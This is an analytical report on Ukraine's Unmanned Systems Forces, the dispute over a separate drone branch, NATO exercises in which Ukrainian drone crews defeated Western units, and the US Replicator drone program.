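# What Western militaries are learning from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces about drones and AI

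## Ukraine's drone branch and the dispute over creating it

The Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) are the branch of Ukraine's armed forces that operates drones in the air, on land and at sea. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the branch in February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion, and Ukraine formally established it on June 11, as Savage reported in *Ukraine establishes world's first unmanned force*. Officers and analysts in NATO countries have since argued about how much of it to copy, given that their forces have more aircraft and costlier weapons than Ukraine's and may have to fight a different kind of war.

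Ukraine turned to drones largely because it was short of other weapons. Russia had more artillery, armor and aircraft. According to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW, drones often made up for Ukraine's missing shells and air-defense missiles. OSW attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, killed and wounded together, to drones. Before the branch existed, Ukrainian brigades began forming their own drone assault companies in early 2023, and the total, including independent units, passed sixty.

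### A branch among many drone units

At first the USF did more training and standard-setting than fighting. *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a branch that generally had no battalions of its own. The branch trained operators, helped other formations plan, and wrote doctrine (a military's agreed account of how it fights) for drone units from squad to battalion. It was in contact with 90 percent of Ukraine's drone makers and had brought more than 170 systems into front-line use.

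The branch gained its fighting units in 2025. That February, Ukraine grouped its five most effective drone assault units into the Drone Line to make a strip 10 to 15 kilometers deep along the front too dangerous for Russian forces to operate in. By mid-2025 the Drone Line had joined the USF, and Robert Brovdi, a businessman until 2022 and commander of one of the five units, had replaced the branch's first commander, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi. ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025) reports that the 414th Brigade, "Magyar's Birds", then doubled in size and gained a long-range strike component, and that the K-2 regiment became the 20th Brigade. The 412th "Nemesis", whose crews also flew against NATO troops in Germany, grew from a regiment to a brigade too. At that point the branch made up 2 percent of Ukraine's defense forces, and Brovdi wanted at least 5 percent, according to MilitaryLand's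 *The Drone Force Continues to Expand*. Another brigade, the 445th, began forming in 2026. Unofficial sources cited in Stanovych's *Second drone brigade in two months* (2026) said the 446th was forming that year as well.

Many drone crews serve outside the USF. Most formations in the Ground Forces have their own drone unit. The National Guard set up the Typhoon unit in August 2024 to support its combat brigades, and also has Lasar's Group, one of the most productive drone units in the country. The Da Vinci Wolves, a battalion at the front, built a ground robot unit. Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones made 95 percent of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The USF claims about a third of all hits. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that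 most drone strikes come from crews outside the USF.

### From reconnaissance to strike

The typical weapon at the front is the first-person view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching through its camera. It carries a bomb of under five kilograms and reaches 10 to 20 kilometers. Heavier multicopters drop bombs and return. One-way attack drones fly much farther and explode on arrival. Other types scout, intercept enemy drones, carry supplies or attack ships.

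Usually one drone finds a target and another strikes it. In Lasar's Group, as Honcharuk describes it in *Time Domain* (2026), fixed-wing reconnaissance drones search for targets. Analysts combine the findings in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, which gives units a shared picture of targets and forces. Strike crews then fly FPV drones or bombers at the target, while ground crews swap batteries and load munitions and technicians keep the radio links working. The unit allots ammunition directly from the reconnaissance findings, which removes a layer of command that would need time to read the reports and choose. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, calls drones that several operators combine in this way a "stack", as distinct from a swarm, in which the drones coordinate themselves.

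The main obstacle is electronic warfare, which jams or fakes the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on. OSW cites estimates that jammers stopped up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024, and that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, partly because of jamming and added armor. One remedy is to control the drone through a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind it, which leaves no radio link to jam. Another is to make the drone partly autonomous.

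Autonomy covers several abilities, and a drone may have one without the others. It may navigate without satellite signals or a pilot, recognize a vehicle in its camera image, or stay locked on a target that a human has picked and steer itself through the last few hundred meters, where jamming is often worst. It may also find, choose and attack a target without human involvement. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukrainian systems use AI for the first three but typically do not carry out the whole process alone. In October 2025, OSW reported that Ukraine had begun testing drones that detect and attack vehicles by themselves, though a human at a command post still decided whether to strike. OSW said this human role would probably not last.

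### Who counts the losses

Almost every argument for the branch cites the share of Russia's losses attributed to it. In *Winning Time*, Honcharuk (2026) credits the USF with about a third of Russia's losses over the past year, although only some 2.5 percent of Ukraine's troops serve in it. That would be about thirteen times its share of Ukraine's troops.

The count comes from the branch itself. Brovdi was the source of the "third of losses" claim in RBC-Ukraine's *"Мадяр" назвав вартість ліквідації одного окупанта для України* in June 2026. He was also the source of an earlier version in the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*, which gives the figure as 35 percent of the "destruction and damage to enemy personnel and other targets". That category is broader than losses because it includes targets that were only damaged, such as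 trucks.

The wording is inconsistent in other places too. *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Claim 100,000 Russian Troops Eliminated in First Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the USF announced 100,000 Russian troops "eliminated" and 350,000 targets struck since the branch's founding a year earlier, but the branch was two years old by then. Ukrinform's *Росія вже втратила 100 тисяч військових через удари Сил безпілотних систем* explains that the count starts on June 11, 2025, when the USF's combat grouping went into action, and that the soldiers in it were hit, not necessarily killed. Brovdi's later totals also combine killed and wounded, including 2,699 infantry in the first five days of October 2026. He says that his pilots count only losses verified in DELTA and that the real toll is therefore higher, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian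 infantry than two months ago*. That rule probably excludes a good deal of guesswork, but it is still an internal check because DELTA belongs to the same military.

Even an exact count would not prove the value of a separate branch. The USF took over five units that were already the best in the country, so some of its results reflect the skill those units brought with them. The other 97.5 percent of the force includes soldiers who hold trenches, drive trucks and treat the wounded, and Russian casualties do not measure their work. Drone crews also benefit from the work of other troops. OSW points out that fortifications and minefields force Russian troops to move in small, dispersed groups, which drones are highly effective against, while artillery and anti-tank missiles help to prevent breakthroughs. The crew that makes the final hit gets the credit for all of this. A fair test would compare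 crews of similar skill and supply inside and outside the branch, but the published totals do not provide that comparison.

### Whether a branch needs a domain

The dispute peaked in late 2023. Most of the senior officers Honcharuk knew opposed a separate branch and wanted to build up drones inside the infantry, aviation and navy. Their best argument was that, under military doctrine, each service corresponds to a domain, the environment in which it fights (land for the army, sea for the navy, air for the air force). Drones work in all three and have no domain of their own, so these officers saw no basis for a separate service. Supporters of the new branch were mostly newcomers from civilian life.

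The dispute was also personal. According to OSW, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, was most likely behind Sukharevskyi's dismissal in 2025. OSW says Syrskyi was reluctant to work with Sukharevskyi, had underestimated drones in 2024 and had blocked Sukharevskyi's plans.

Honcharuk, a former prime minister, has a stake in the dispute. He advised Sukharevskyi, built the team that created the Nemesis unit, and chairs UFORCE, a British-Ukrainian company that makes autonomous weapons. He grants that the generals were right within existing doctrine, but he wants to change the doctrine. He argues that a domain is better understood as a game with its own objective and rules than as a place, since people can play football, hockey or rugby on the same field. NATO already recognizes cyberspace as a domain because the contest there follows its own logic.

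In his view, the USF is the service built for a contest over time. A new weapon or tactic works at the front until the enemy finds an answer, and the side that adapts faster gets more of these periods of advantage. He distinguishes the pace at which a force changes its methods from tempo, the pace at which it carries out operations with its current ones. A unit that revises its tactics and equipment every six weeks will hold the initiative against one that does so once a year, although the slower side can keep fighting by accepting losses of men and materiel, as Russia does. On this view, a commander should judge a decision by how much time it gains before the enemy adapts.

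In his May 2026 paper, *Time Domain*, Honcharuk acknowledges the obvious objection that the speed of adaptation is an attribute of a fighting force, not an environment. He concedes that nobody can occupy or patrol time, but argues that domains are tools for planning and command, and that if cyberspace has its own commands and funding, the adaptation cycle should too.

The comparison with cyberspace is weaker than it looks. An infantry battalion can leave most of the work of attacking and defending networks to a cyber force, but no battalion can leave its own adaptation to another service. An air-defense battery that waits for the drone branch to adapt on its behalf will adapt late.

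Honcharuk's evidence supports the same conclusion. He finds that successful Ukrainian units combine operations, analysis, research and production under one commander, "regardless of branch of service". One of his two main cases, Lasar's Group, belongs to the National Guard. He credits it with destroying $12 billion worth of Russian equipment, against more than $3 billion for Nemesis. The totals may cover different periods and targets, so they don't prove that Lasar's Group is four times as effective, but they do show that a drone unit can succeed outside the USF. Kyiv later made the founder of Lasar's Group deputy commander of the Air Force, with orders to reform air defense, and Honcharuk takes this as a sign that the same principle applies in every domain. If he is right, his evidence supports a way of building units rather than any one service.

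The generals' premise that a branch needs its own domain is no stronger. Ukraine's airborne troops and special operations forces have their own commands without having their own domains, so the country never followed that rule. The practical question is what a separate organization can do for drone crews that a brigade cannot.

Bondar's article for CSIS gives the most useful explanation of why drone units need a permanent organization. New versions of drones and their software can appear within a day or two, and troops need someone to bring them to the front, teach people to use them and report faults to the maker. All three units she studied (the USF, Typhoon and the Da Vinci Wolves' robot team) grew out of pilots and operators helping one another before any headquarters recognized them. Such informal networks depend on particular people, but a permanent organization can write down what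 those people know and teach it to brigades that don't have them. Sukharevskyi's slides in *Frontline Technology Innovation* (2025) justify the branch on much the same grounds, citing speed of innovation, common doctrine, operator training and direct contact with engineers. These arguments do not settle who should command the strike crews, since only one of Bondar's three cases was a separate branch.

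A similar dispute began in the United States when some members of Congress proposed a Drone Corps for the US Army. Hollenbeck (2026) opposes the idea, arguing that separate branches for tanks and aircraft led to poor coordination with the rest of the force. He proposes placing a smaller drone formation, modeled on the 11th Air Assault Division, inside an ordinary division or corps to develop and test tactics. The plan for a US Autonomous Warfare Command has since made whether to separate drone forces a practical question in Washington.

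### Learning against an enemy who also learns

Speed of adaptation matters a great deal even if it is not a domain. Curtis Buzzard, a retired American lieutenant general, led the US and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than thirty trips there in two years. His *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026) describes a cycle in which a force observes what works and why, learns from it, adapts its equipment, tactics and training, fights or experiments with the result, and starts again. The side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. "Learning velocity", he writes, "is a form of combat power". That makes it a quality of a whole force, which is close to what Honcharuk's critics argue.

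Buzzard sees limits to the Ukrainian army as a model. It remains weak in officer education and has yet to build an empowered corps of sergeants. Artillery and mines still matter, above all in weather that hampers drones. He also thinks peacetime cannot reproduce Ukraine's urgency. Honcharuk similarly attributes the speed of Ukrainian units to necessity at the front, and he leaves open how armies with other cultures could adopt his model. This is a serious gap for a Western force, which can copy the organization chart and still lack whatever made Ukrainian units quick.

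Fast learning also gives less of an advantage when the enemy learns too. In February 2024, CNAS published a study of the war up to August 2023 and concluded that drones had changed the battlefield without giving either side a decisive edge. Much of the technology was commercial, so each side could soon copy the other. Ukraine pioneered FPV attacks, and Russia was using them against Ukraine's counteroffensive by the summer of 2023. CNAS judged that drones were more important for reconnaissance than for strikes or any other job, and that even large numbers of small drones could not match an artillery barrage. RUSI, a British defense institute, also argues this last point.

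Ukraine and Russia have kept copying each other. Ukraine had fiber-optic drones in 2023 but dropped the idea in favor of AI guidance. Russia fielded its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers to help push Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region. By April 2025, Ukraine was delivering new ones to its units. Russia has also copied Ukraine's drone branch and now has its own Unmanned Systems Forces, with a central command over development, purchasing, training and deployment, according to Parfonov (2026) in *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*. Syrskyi, citing Ukrainian intelligence, put their strength at 101,000 in April 2026 and the target for the end of the year at 165,500, as reported in Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026).

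CNAS has since used stronger language about drones. About a year after the 2024 study, Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs its defense program, said in The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn From Ukraine's Drone Revolution* that small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", though only out to 20 kilometers. She still called them a complement to other weapons. One Ukrainian unit told her that it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission, because older ones would need changes to work against the latest jamming. By September 2025, CNAS had turned to the danger drones posed to American troops. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote that cheap drones had "democratized mass precision fires". According to the summary in CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), they found the United States so poorly defended against these drones that it risked defeat in a war with China.

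The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and argues that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, the strategists' term for a structural shift in warfare. This contradicts the title of the 2024 study more than its finding about advantage, because two enemies can stay level through such a shift if both adapt to it. Armies that have not adapted are then at risk, and Pettyjohn and Campbell count the American one among them.

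## Exercises in which Ukrainian drone teams defeated NATO units

Part of the argument that Western armies have not adapted is based on their own exercises. In three exercises between May 2025 and May 2026, small Ukrainian drone teams joined the opposing force, the troops who play the enemy, and "destroyed" many NATO vehicles. Most published details come from participants and from officials who spoke to journalists, and their accounts differ in places.

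### Estonia and Sweden

Hedgehog 2025 brought more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries to Estonia in May 2025. The exercise became widely known only in February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal described one scenario in which several thousand troops from a British brigade and an Estonian division attacked. About ten Ukrainians mock-destroyed 17 armored vehicles and carried out 30 strikes in half a day, according to the Journal's account as relayed in *Ukraine's Drone Warfare Shows Two Battalions Could Be Wiped Out* (Litnarovych, 2026). A participant recalled that the attackers walked around without disguise and left tents and vehicles in plain view.

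In *Ukrainian Drone Operators Crushed NATO Troops During Exercises. Here's How*, Khomenko and Frolova write that the Ukrainian participants included bomber crews from the 412th Nemesis and FPV crews from the 427th Rarog, both part of the USF, as well as military intelligence operators and DELTA specialists. The Ukrainians had to strike vehicles, mine roads and fly supplies to their own side. They said afterwards that NATO armor had driven in long columns and that nobody had checked the routes for mines.

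A more dramatic figure from Hedgehog, two battalions eliminated in a day, refers to a larger force. Aivar Hanniotti, who coordinates drones for the Estonian Defense League and led about 100 Estonians and Ukrainians, was speaking of the opposing side as a whole, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*. He said the NATO units never reached his drone operators. His unit flew more than 30 drones over less than four square miles, fewer than crews typically fly over the real front. Lieutenant Colonel Arbo Probal of the Estonian Defence Forces said the planners wanted to cause friction, stress and "cognitive overload" as soon as possible. Neither Litnarovych nor Militarnyi explains how umpires scored a strike.

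A year later, Sweden held the Aurora 26 exercise from April 27 to May 13, 2026. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Aurora 26 is underway* (2026), 18,000 soldiers from 13 countries took part. Much of the exercise took place on Gotland, a Swedish island in the middle of the Baltic. Two pilots told the Kyiv Independent, in *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* (2026), that 15 Ukrainians took part, with only six in the field at any time. They flew in three missions: a raid on an airfield, a special forces mission, and the defense of a position against Leopard 2 tanks and CV90 infantry fighting vehicles.

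The 1st Azov Corps, the Ukrainians' parent formation, said its crews broke the airfield's defenses in under 20 minutes without losing a drone. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Drone Teams 'Demolish' NATO Troops in Swedish Exercise* (2026) reports that in the armored attack, the crews and the Swedish pilots beside them "wiped out" 28 of about 32 major pieces of equipment. One of the pilots said they lost count after 30. Both numbers may be right, because another pilot told AP, in *Ukrainian drone pilots turn a military exercise in Sweden* (2026), that the organizers stopped the training three times so troops could work out what to do better. The corps also said the organizers reduced its pilots' role in some stages to let other units finish their training.

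The organizers on Gotland deliberately sent some defenders out without anti-drone technology to see what drones would do to them, according to Forces News' *Ukrainian drone operators bring frontline lessons to Sweden's largest military exercise* (2026). Other defenders had jammers, but these made so little difference that the Ukrainians never needed the fiber-optic drones they had brought, which are immune to radio jamming.

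NATO's *Allied forces deploy to Latvia and Gotland for large-scale Swedish-led exercise* (2026) identifies these crews as members of Ukraine's National Guard, which is separate from the USF. Kyiv Post describes one of the two units, the drone battalion of the 1st National Guard Brigade, as fairly typical of those at the front. Aurora is therefore not evidence for a separate drone branch, but it suggests that NATO troops would have trouble with ordinary Ukrainian crews as well as the best ones, and perhaps with experienced Russian crews too.

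### An armored brigade at Hohenfels

The US Army held Combined Resolve 26-07 at its training center in Hohenfels, Bavaria, from April 9 to May 10, 2026, with more than 3,600 participants from seven nations, according to Corregidor's *Combined Resolve 26-07* (2026), an Army video. About 3,500 were Americans, mostly from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division, which was finishing nine months in Poland, Lithuania and Estonia. Crews from the 412th Nemesis reinforced the center's opposing force. The American brigade's commander, Colonel Michael Ziegelhofer, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the opposing force had "all the capabilities that we'd expect to face in a fight".

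The Wall Street Journal reported the outcome in August, and LB.ua's *412th Nemesis Regiment soldiers defeat US troops during training exercise in Germany* (2026) summarizes its story. The Americans, equipped with the Army's standard electronic warfare and counter-drone systems, had to take a defended position. Reconnaissance drones spotted the dust from their heavy vehicles, and bomber and FPV drones then attacked. Nobody fired live munitions. An observer declared a kill when a drone flew over or close to a vehicle, as NDTV's *US Weapons Faced Off Against Ukraine Drones In War Drill* explains. US officials told the Journal that the Ukrainians eliminated the brigade. The kills came so quickly that controllers had to send "destroyed" vehicles back in as new units.

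James Andreasen (2026), who coordinated the Ukrainians' participation, confirms this account in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*. He writes that the drones found moving vehicles within minutes and that the Ukrainians won despite artificial limits on what they could do. He also says he expected the Americans to lose badly and hoped that a defeat would push Army leaders to supply drones and training faster, as a Pentagon directive had ordered in July 2025.

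The Army repeated the scenario over two weeks. An Army representative said arriving units did better as they learned to disperse, hide and use electronic warfare, and that newer mobile brigades with the latest equipment did much better. But it is hard to tell how much the Americans improved, because the Ukrainians, their most dangerous opponents, changed sides halfway through and began helping them attack. The representative said the Ukrainian methods also worked well in the attack, which matters because most of Ukraine's own experience since 2023 has been in defense.

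Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company of Bradley fighting vehicles in the exercise, disputes that it was a rout. His Task & Purpose article, *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, describes ten days of training. Ukrainian drones were already overhead when his column filed through the only gate into the training area. His company lacked the counter-drone equipment he wanted because his brigade was not one the Army uses to test new technology. Within hours his soldiers had spread out and hidden their Bradleys in thick trees. They drove through steep gullies, sometimes across 40-degree slopes, because they expected the drones to be watching the roads.

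The company still lost Bradleys and tanks, but Watson concludes that armor remained an asset because it protected the crews and carried them over ground that would have slowed lighter units. He also noticed that the opposing force needed soldiers on the ground to exploit what its drones found. He writes that "the skies cleared up" when his company went after the Nemesis drone crews.

Watson's account and the Journal's are compatible, because a brigade can lose most of its vehicles while one of its companies learns quickly, and Watson gives no count of his losses. Watson and Andreasen also describe different tasks. Andreasen writes about an armored attack, whereas Watson's company spent its first days preparing a defense, with some movement to find and destroy the enemy, and went on the offensive on the sixth day, when Nemesis was about to join its side. Watson's experience is good evidence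 that concealment and difficult terrain help, but weaker evidence that an armored force can attack despite enemy drones. His most valuable observation is probably about hunting the pilots, which the attackers at Hedgehog never got far enough to do.

### How much a simulated kill is worth

A drone that reaches a vehicle may still fail to destroy it. The best-known estimate of how often drones fail comes from RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025. Thomas Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel at the Institute for Defense Analyses, cites its finding in *What Military Revolution?* that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. He blames jamming, bad weather, terrain and pilots' mistakes, and adds that armor withstood the drones that got through.

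If 40 percent of drones hit their targets, 30 hits require 75 launches (30 ÷ 0.4). At 20 percent, they require 150 (30 ÷ 0.2). Suppose, for illustration, that half of those hits leave the vehicle able to fight. Thirty kills would then require 150 to 300 launches.

Launching 75 to 150 drones over twelve hours would be a lot of work for a ten-person team like the one at Hedgehog. The team would have to launch one every five to ten minutes while also preparing munitions and finding targets. The comparison is loose because some of the team flew reusable bombers. It also depends on what the estimate measures. OSW cites the same range as the share of FPV strikes that fail to destroy their target, and on that reading 75 to 150 launches would be enough for 30 kills.

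Cutting every exercise score by 60 to 80 percent would overcorrect, though, because that estimate already includes drones lost to jamming on the way. A drone that hovered over a Bradley at Hohenfels had already made it past whatever jamming the brigade managed. The scoring mostly leaves out the end of the flight, including the final dive, the warhead, any added armor, and gunfire from the crew. On Gotland, a soldier got out of a Leopard tank and shot at a reconnaissance drone, but troops there were loading blanks, so he could not have brought it down.

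The hit rate has probably also changed since 2024. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes fiber-optic control as an important response to jamming, and automatic guidance for the final approach has become more common. Both should raise the hit rate, although better defenses will offset some of the gain. A NATO unit might also face a higher rate than the Russians did, because RUSI's estimate reflects Russian jamming, and the jamming on Gotland did not hinder the Ukrainians.

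Vehicles at the front are still in danger despite drones' low hit rates. The Kyiv Independent reports that small drones still cause most casualties and that both sides use them extensively. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters, in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), that tanks no longer enter open fields and that his T-72 stays hidden under netting. The attackers at Hedgehog and Hohenfels faced much the same danger, so the exercises are realistic in at least this respect.

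The strongest evidence from these exercises concerns detection. A drone crew must find a vehicle before hovering over it, and the Ukrainians found NATO vehicles quickly in all three exercises, on different terrain and against different armies. The number of kills is much less reliable. Losing an exercise is not unusual, because training centers set out to expose weaknesses. At a Norwegian exercise in 2025, according to Militarnyi, the organizers asked Finnish reservists playing the enemy to go easier on American troops. The Ukrainian results stand out because small teams achieved them with cheap equipment.

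### The dispute over maneuver

Some American officers accept all this but doubt that it applies to their army, which trains for maneuver warfare, where combined forces move rapidly to defeat an enemy rather than wear it down. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* reports their argument that drones dominate in Ukraine only because the front barely moves. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks the front stopped moving because of drones.

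*Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026), published two months before Combined Resolve, makes the fullest case for the American view. Salinas and LeVay argue that cavalry dominated medieval Europe because the states that had once trained and paid disciplined infantry had collapsed, and that it lost its dominance when the Swiss produced such infantry again. They think drones have filled a similar gap in Ukraine. Russia's advance on Kyiv in 2022 outran its supplies, left tanks without infantry and lacked steady air support. When the advance failed, Russia settled into a war of fixed positions, which suits drones because targets stay put and pilots can work from safe places.

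Salinas and LeVay argue that an army that moved fast and controlled the air would drive the drone pilots from their positions, and drones would become "dangerous but limited". In 2025 they had written that drones were a military revolution, but they changed their minds. They also concede that Western analysts, including themselves, may have judged Russia too much by Western ideas of good fighting, and that endurance and attrition may come to define modern combat.

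Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe argue that drones fit poorly with the US Army's culture, which favors tempo and initiative, and that building the force around them would make it rely more on Russian-style firepower and attrition. They would rather focus on countering enemy drones. In a response for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Special Forces officer Major Charlie Phelps agrees that the Army should keep its way of fighting but thinks drones would strengthen it. Reconnaissance drones can find gaps in a defense for tanks to drive through, and small units with FPV drones don't have to wait for aircraft or artillery. The second half of Combined Resolve supports Phelps's view, if the Army representative was right that Ukrainian methods helped the Americans attack.

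Retired Lieutenant General Eric Wesley compares the drone to the machine gun of 1914. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he argues that drones have made movement more dangerous but no less necessary, because a drone cannot take or hold ground. The machine gun stopped armies until engineers built the tank, and he expects some mix of jamming, directed-energy weapons, cheap interceptors and ground robots to restore movement again. Wesley has a commercial interest in that forecast, since he advises a counter-drone company and sits on the boards of firms in related fields. His comparison is also less comforting than he suggests, because infantry died in great numbers during the years before the tank arrived. An army that went to war without a way to counter drones would be similarly exposed.

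Andreasen replies to all of them that maneuver has to be demonstrated. Senior leaders often tell him that American forces will "fight differently". An American brigade tried to do so at Hohenfels, using current doctrine, but the dust it raised as it moved gave it away to the drones. He attributes the Ukrainian success mainly to a system of constant reconnaissance, specialized crews, direct communication between units and a shared picture in DELTA. If he is right, an army that bought the same drones without the rest of that system would get much less from them.

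The exercise is evidence against any simple claim that movement protects a force. It is a less complete test of the argument made by Salinas and LeVay. They say that drones depend on secure launch sites and that nobody has yet seen them used when two large forces meet before either has dug in. At Hohenfels, the brigade attacked a position that the enemy already held. The training area measures 14 by 27 kilometers, according to Watson, so a crew in the middle whose drones reached 15 kilometers could have hit almost any part of it. The Americans had no room to go around the enemy. They might have room on a larger battlefield, where they would also expect aircraft and long-range artillery to attack the drone crews first.

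That expectation may be the weakest part of the American position. An article in Small Wars Journal describes US maneuver units' habit of assuming that others will clear the way before they advance, and finds that training scenarios reinforce it. Ukrainian units instead plan for the air and the radio spectrum to stay contested throughout. If American air and artillery strikes only partly succeeded, the brigade would face conditions closer to those it faced in Bavaria.

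RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* raises a different doubt about copying Ukraine. Ukrainian units have adapted to wearing down Russian forces while defending a wide area, whereas NATO is preparing its leading troops to retake ground that Russia has seized. RUSI argues that it is "not axiomatic" that retaking ground calls for the same methods. This is a sound reason to choose carefully among Ukrainian practices, but it doesn't make an armored column any harder to detect. Troops who have to retake ground must move across it, and movement exposed the brigade at Hohenfels.

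The Army returned to Hohenfels in August 2026 for another exercise, Saber Junction. About a dozen Ukrainians took part, some of them embedded in the 173rd Airborne Brigade as advisers. ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026) reported that about half of the brigade's engagements began with drone contact. An Army official said that units were receiving one-way attack drones down to company level, but that leaders had not yet decided how to organize ground forces for drone warfare. The official thought this would take more than "adding drones to an infantry battalion".

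## Replicator and the American drone programs that followed

Three years before Saber Junction, the Pentagon set out to buy cheap drones in large numbers. On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator Initiative, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems in multiple domains within 18 to 24 months. Attritable means cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Hicks had China in mind, and the war in Ukraine shaped the program less than one might expect from its timing.

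### The argument for cheap mass

General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, concluded several years before Replicator that China would out-produce the United States and that better American technology would no longer make up the difference. He said in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that autonomous systems were "a way to make yourself bigger than you are".

Michael Horowitz, a deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, had advocated a similar idea, which he calls precise mass, for about a decade. Militaries once had to choose between a small number of costly, accurate weapons and a large number that mostly missed. Cheap sensors and software now let them field accurate weapons in large numbers. The enemy must then use up expensive interceptors or risk losing expensive targets.

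In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs Replicator's successor, gave an example of this cost exchange in which an adversary attacks a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. The ship costs as much as 20,000 of those drones, so even if only one in a thousand got through, each hit would cost the attacker $100 million. But one small warhead may damage a ship without sinking it, and the attacker has to find the ship first. Marks was also describing a threat to American ships, and the United States gains from large numbers of cheap drones only if it can use them against China at least as well as China can use them against the United States.

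In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, trace Replicator to China's military growth and to requests from US Indo-Pacific Command. They note that Ukraine, Russia and Iran had only begun to mass-produce drones in the summer of 2023. Ukraine influenced Replicator more through the people who worked on it. T.S. Allen, who later directed its first phase, had spent a year and a half on Ukrainian issues. He was frustrated that Ukrainians updated drone software in days or weeks while the Pentagon took months or years. The team also chose the Switchblade, a one-way attack drone that Ukraine was already using. One official recalled that the manufacturer was still producing it in single digits.

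### How Replicator worked

Hicks wanted to prove that the Pentagon could field new weapons quickly under existing laws and budgets. Many American weapons work as prototypes but never reach mass production, and Replicator was supposed to get a group of them there.

The military services nominated drones that were close to ready, and the regional commands stated what they needed. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, coordinated the effort, but the services did most of the buying. Officials worked through the approvals in parallel, which according to Hicks and Sherman took about three months instead of the usual one to two years. Hicks approved the first batch of systems in December 2023, and troops received the first drones about five months later. She approved a second batch in mid-2024, with more emphasis on software to let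 different kinds of drones communicate and work together. Replicator 2, a separate effort, aimed to defend bases against drones.

The plan called for about $500 million in each of two annual budgets. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so the Pentagon had to take some of the money from programs that were spending slowly. If the total of $1 billion bought between 2,000 and 5,000 systems, each cost roughly $200,000 to $500,000, including its share of the software. Replicator's "cheap" systems were therefore quite different from the FPV drones that Ukrainian crews use up every day.

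### What arrived by August 2025

Allen said that when he left in mid-2025, the program had delivered "hundreds" of drones and had thousands more on contract. The deadline was then about two months away. Industry probably missed it, because it would have had to deliver well over a thousand systems in those two months after delivering only hundreds in the previous year.

Hicks and Sherman are more cautious. They left the Pentagon in January 2025 believing the program was on track, and write that they "cannot say for sure" whether it met the goal. Much of the record is classified. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of systems, which suggests it had not yet fielded them.

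Outside accounts are harsher. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* says that the drones had persistent technical faults, fitted poorly with existing command systems and cost too much to build in quantity, and that some were unfinished or little more than concepts. It adds that Replicator never obtained software able to direct large swarms of different drones. The article gives no figures for any of these failings. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former deputy director, told Brookings that the team spent much of its money on software because thousands of drones are of little use to a commander who cannot direct them. She said the team also knowingly bet on new companies that might not be able to produce in volume within two years. Her account explains the shortfall but does not really contradict the critics, since a program can pay for software and still not have it working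 by the deadline.

Representative Mike Gallagher warned at a congressional hearing against paying for drones with money meant for long-range anti-ship missiles, and Hicks assured him that she would not. According to Defense One, lawmakers also grew frustrated that they could not see the drones' lifetime costs. Replicator did not have its own budget line, so officials repeatedly had to move money from elsewhere.

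Hicks and Sherman give a good reason for that arrangement. A month before the launch, Senate appropriators had objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs between budgets, so Hicks could begin in 2023 only by using existing money and leaving the services in charge. This made the program possible but left it without a permanent home. Hicks and Sherman concede that disclosing the total cost earlier might have avoided some of the criticism.

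Replicator did change some units. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took command. A year later, Replicator had supplied him with Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, and in exercises they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing everything that still needed fixing. Allen thought the Army probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered.

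### Faster buying and a much larger budget

In July 2025, Hegseth issued the memo "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance", the directive that Andreasen wanted Army leaders to act on. That November, the Army said it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years.

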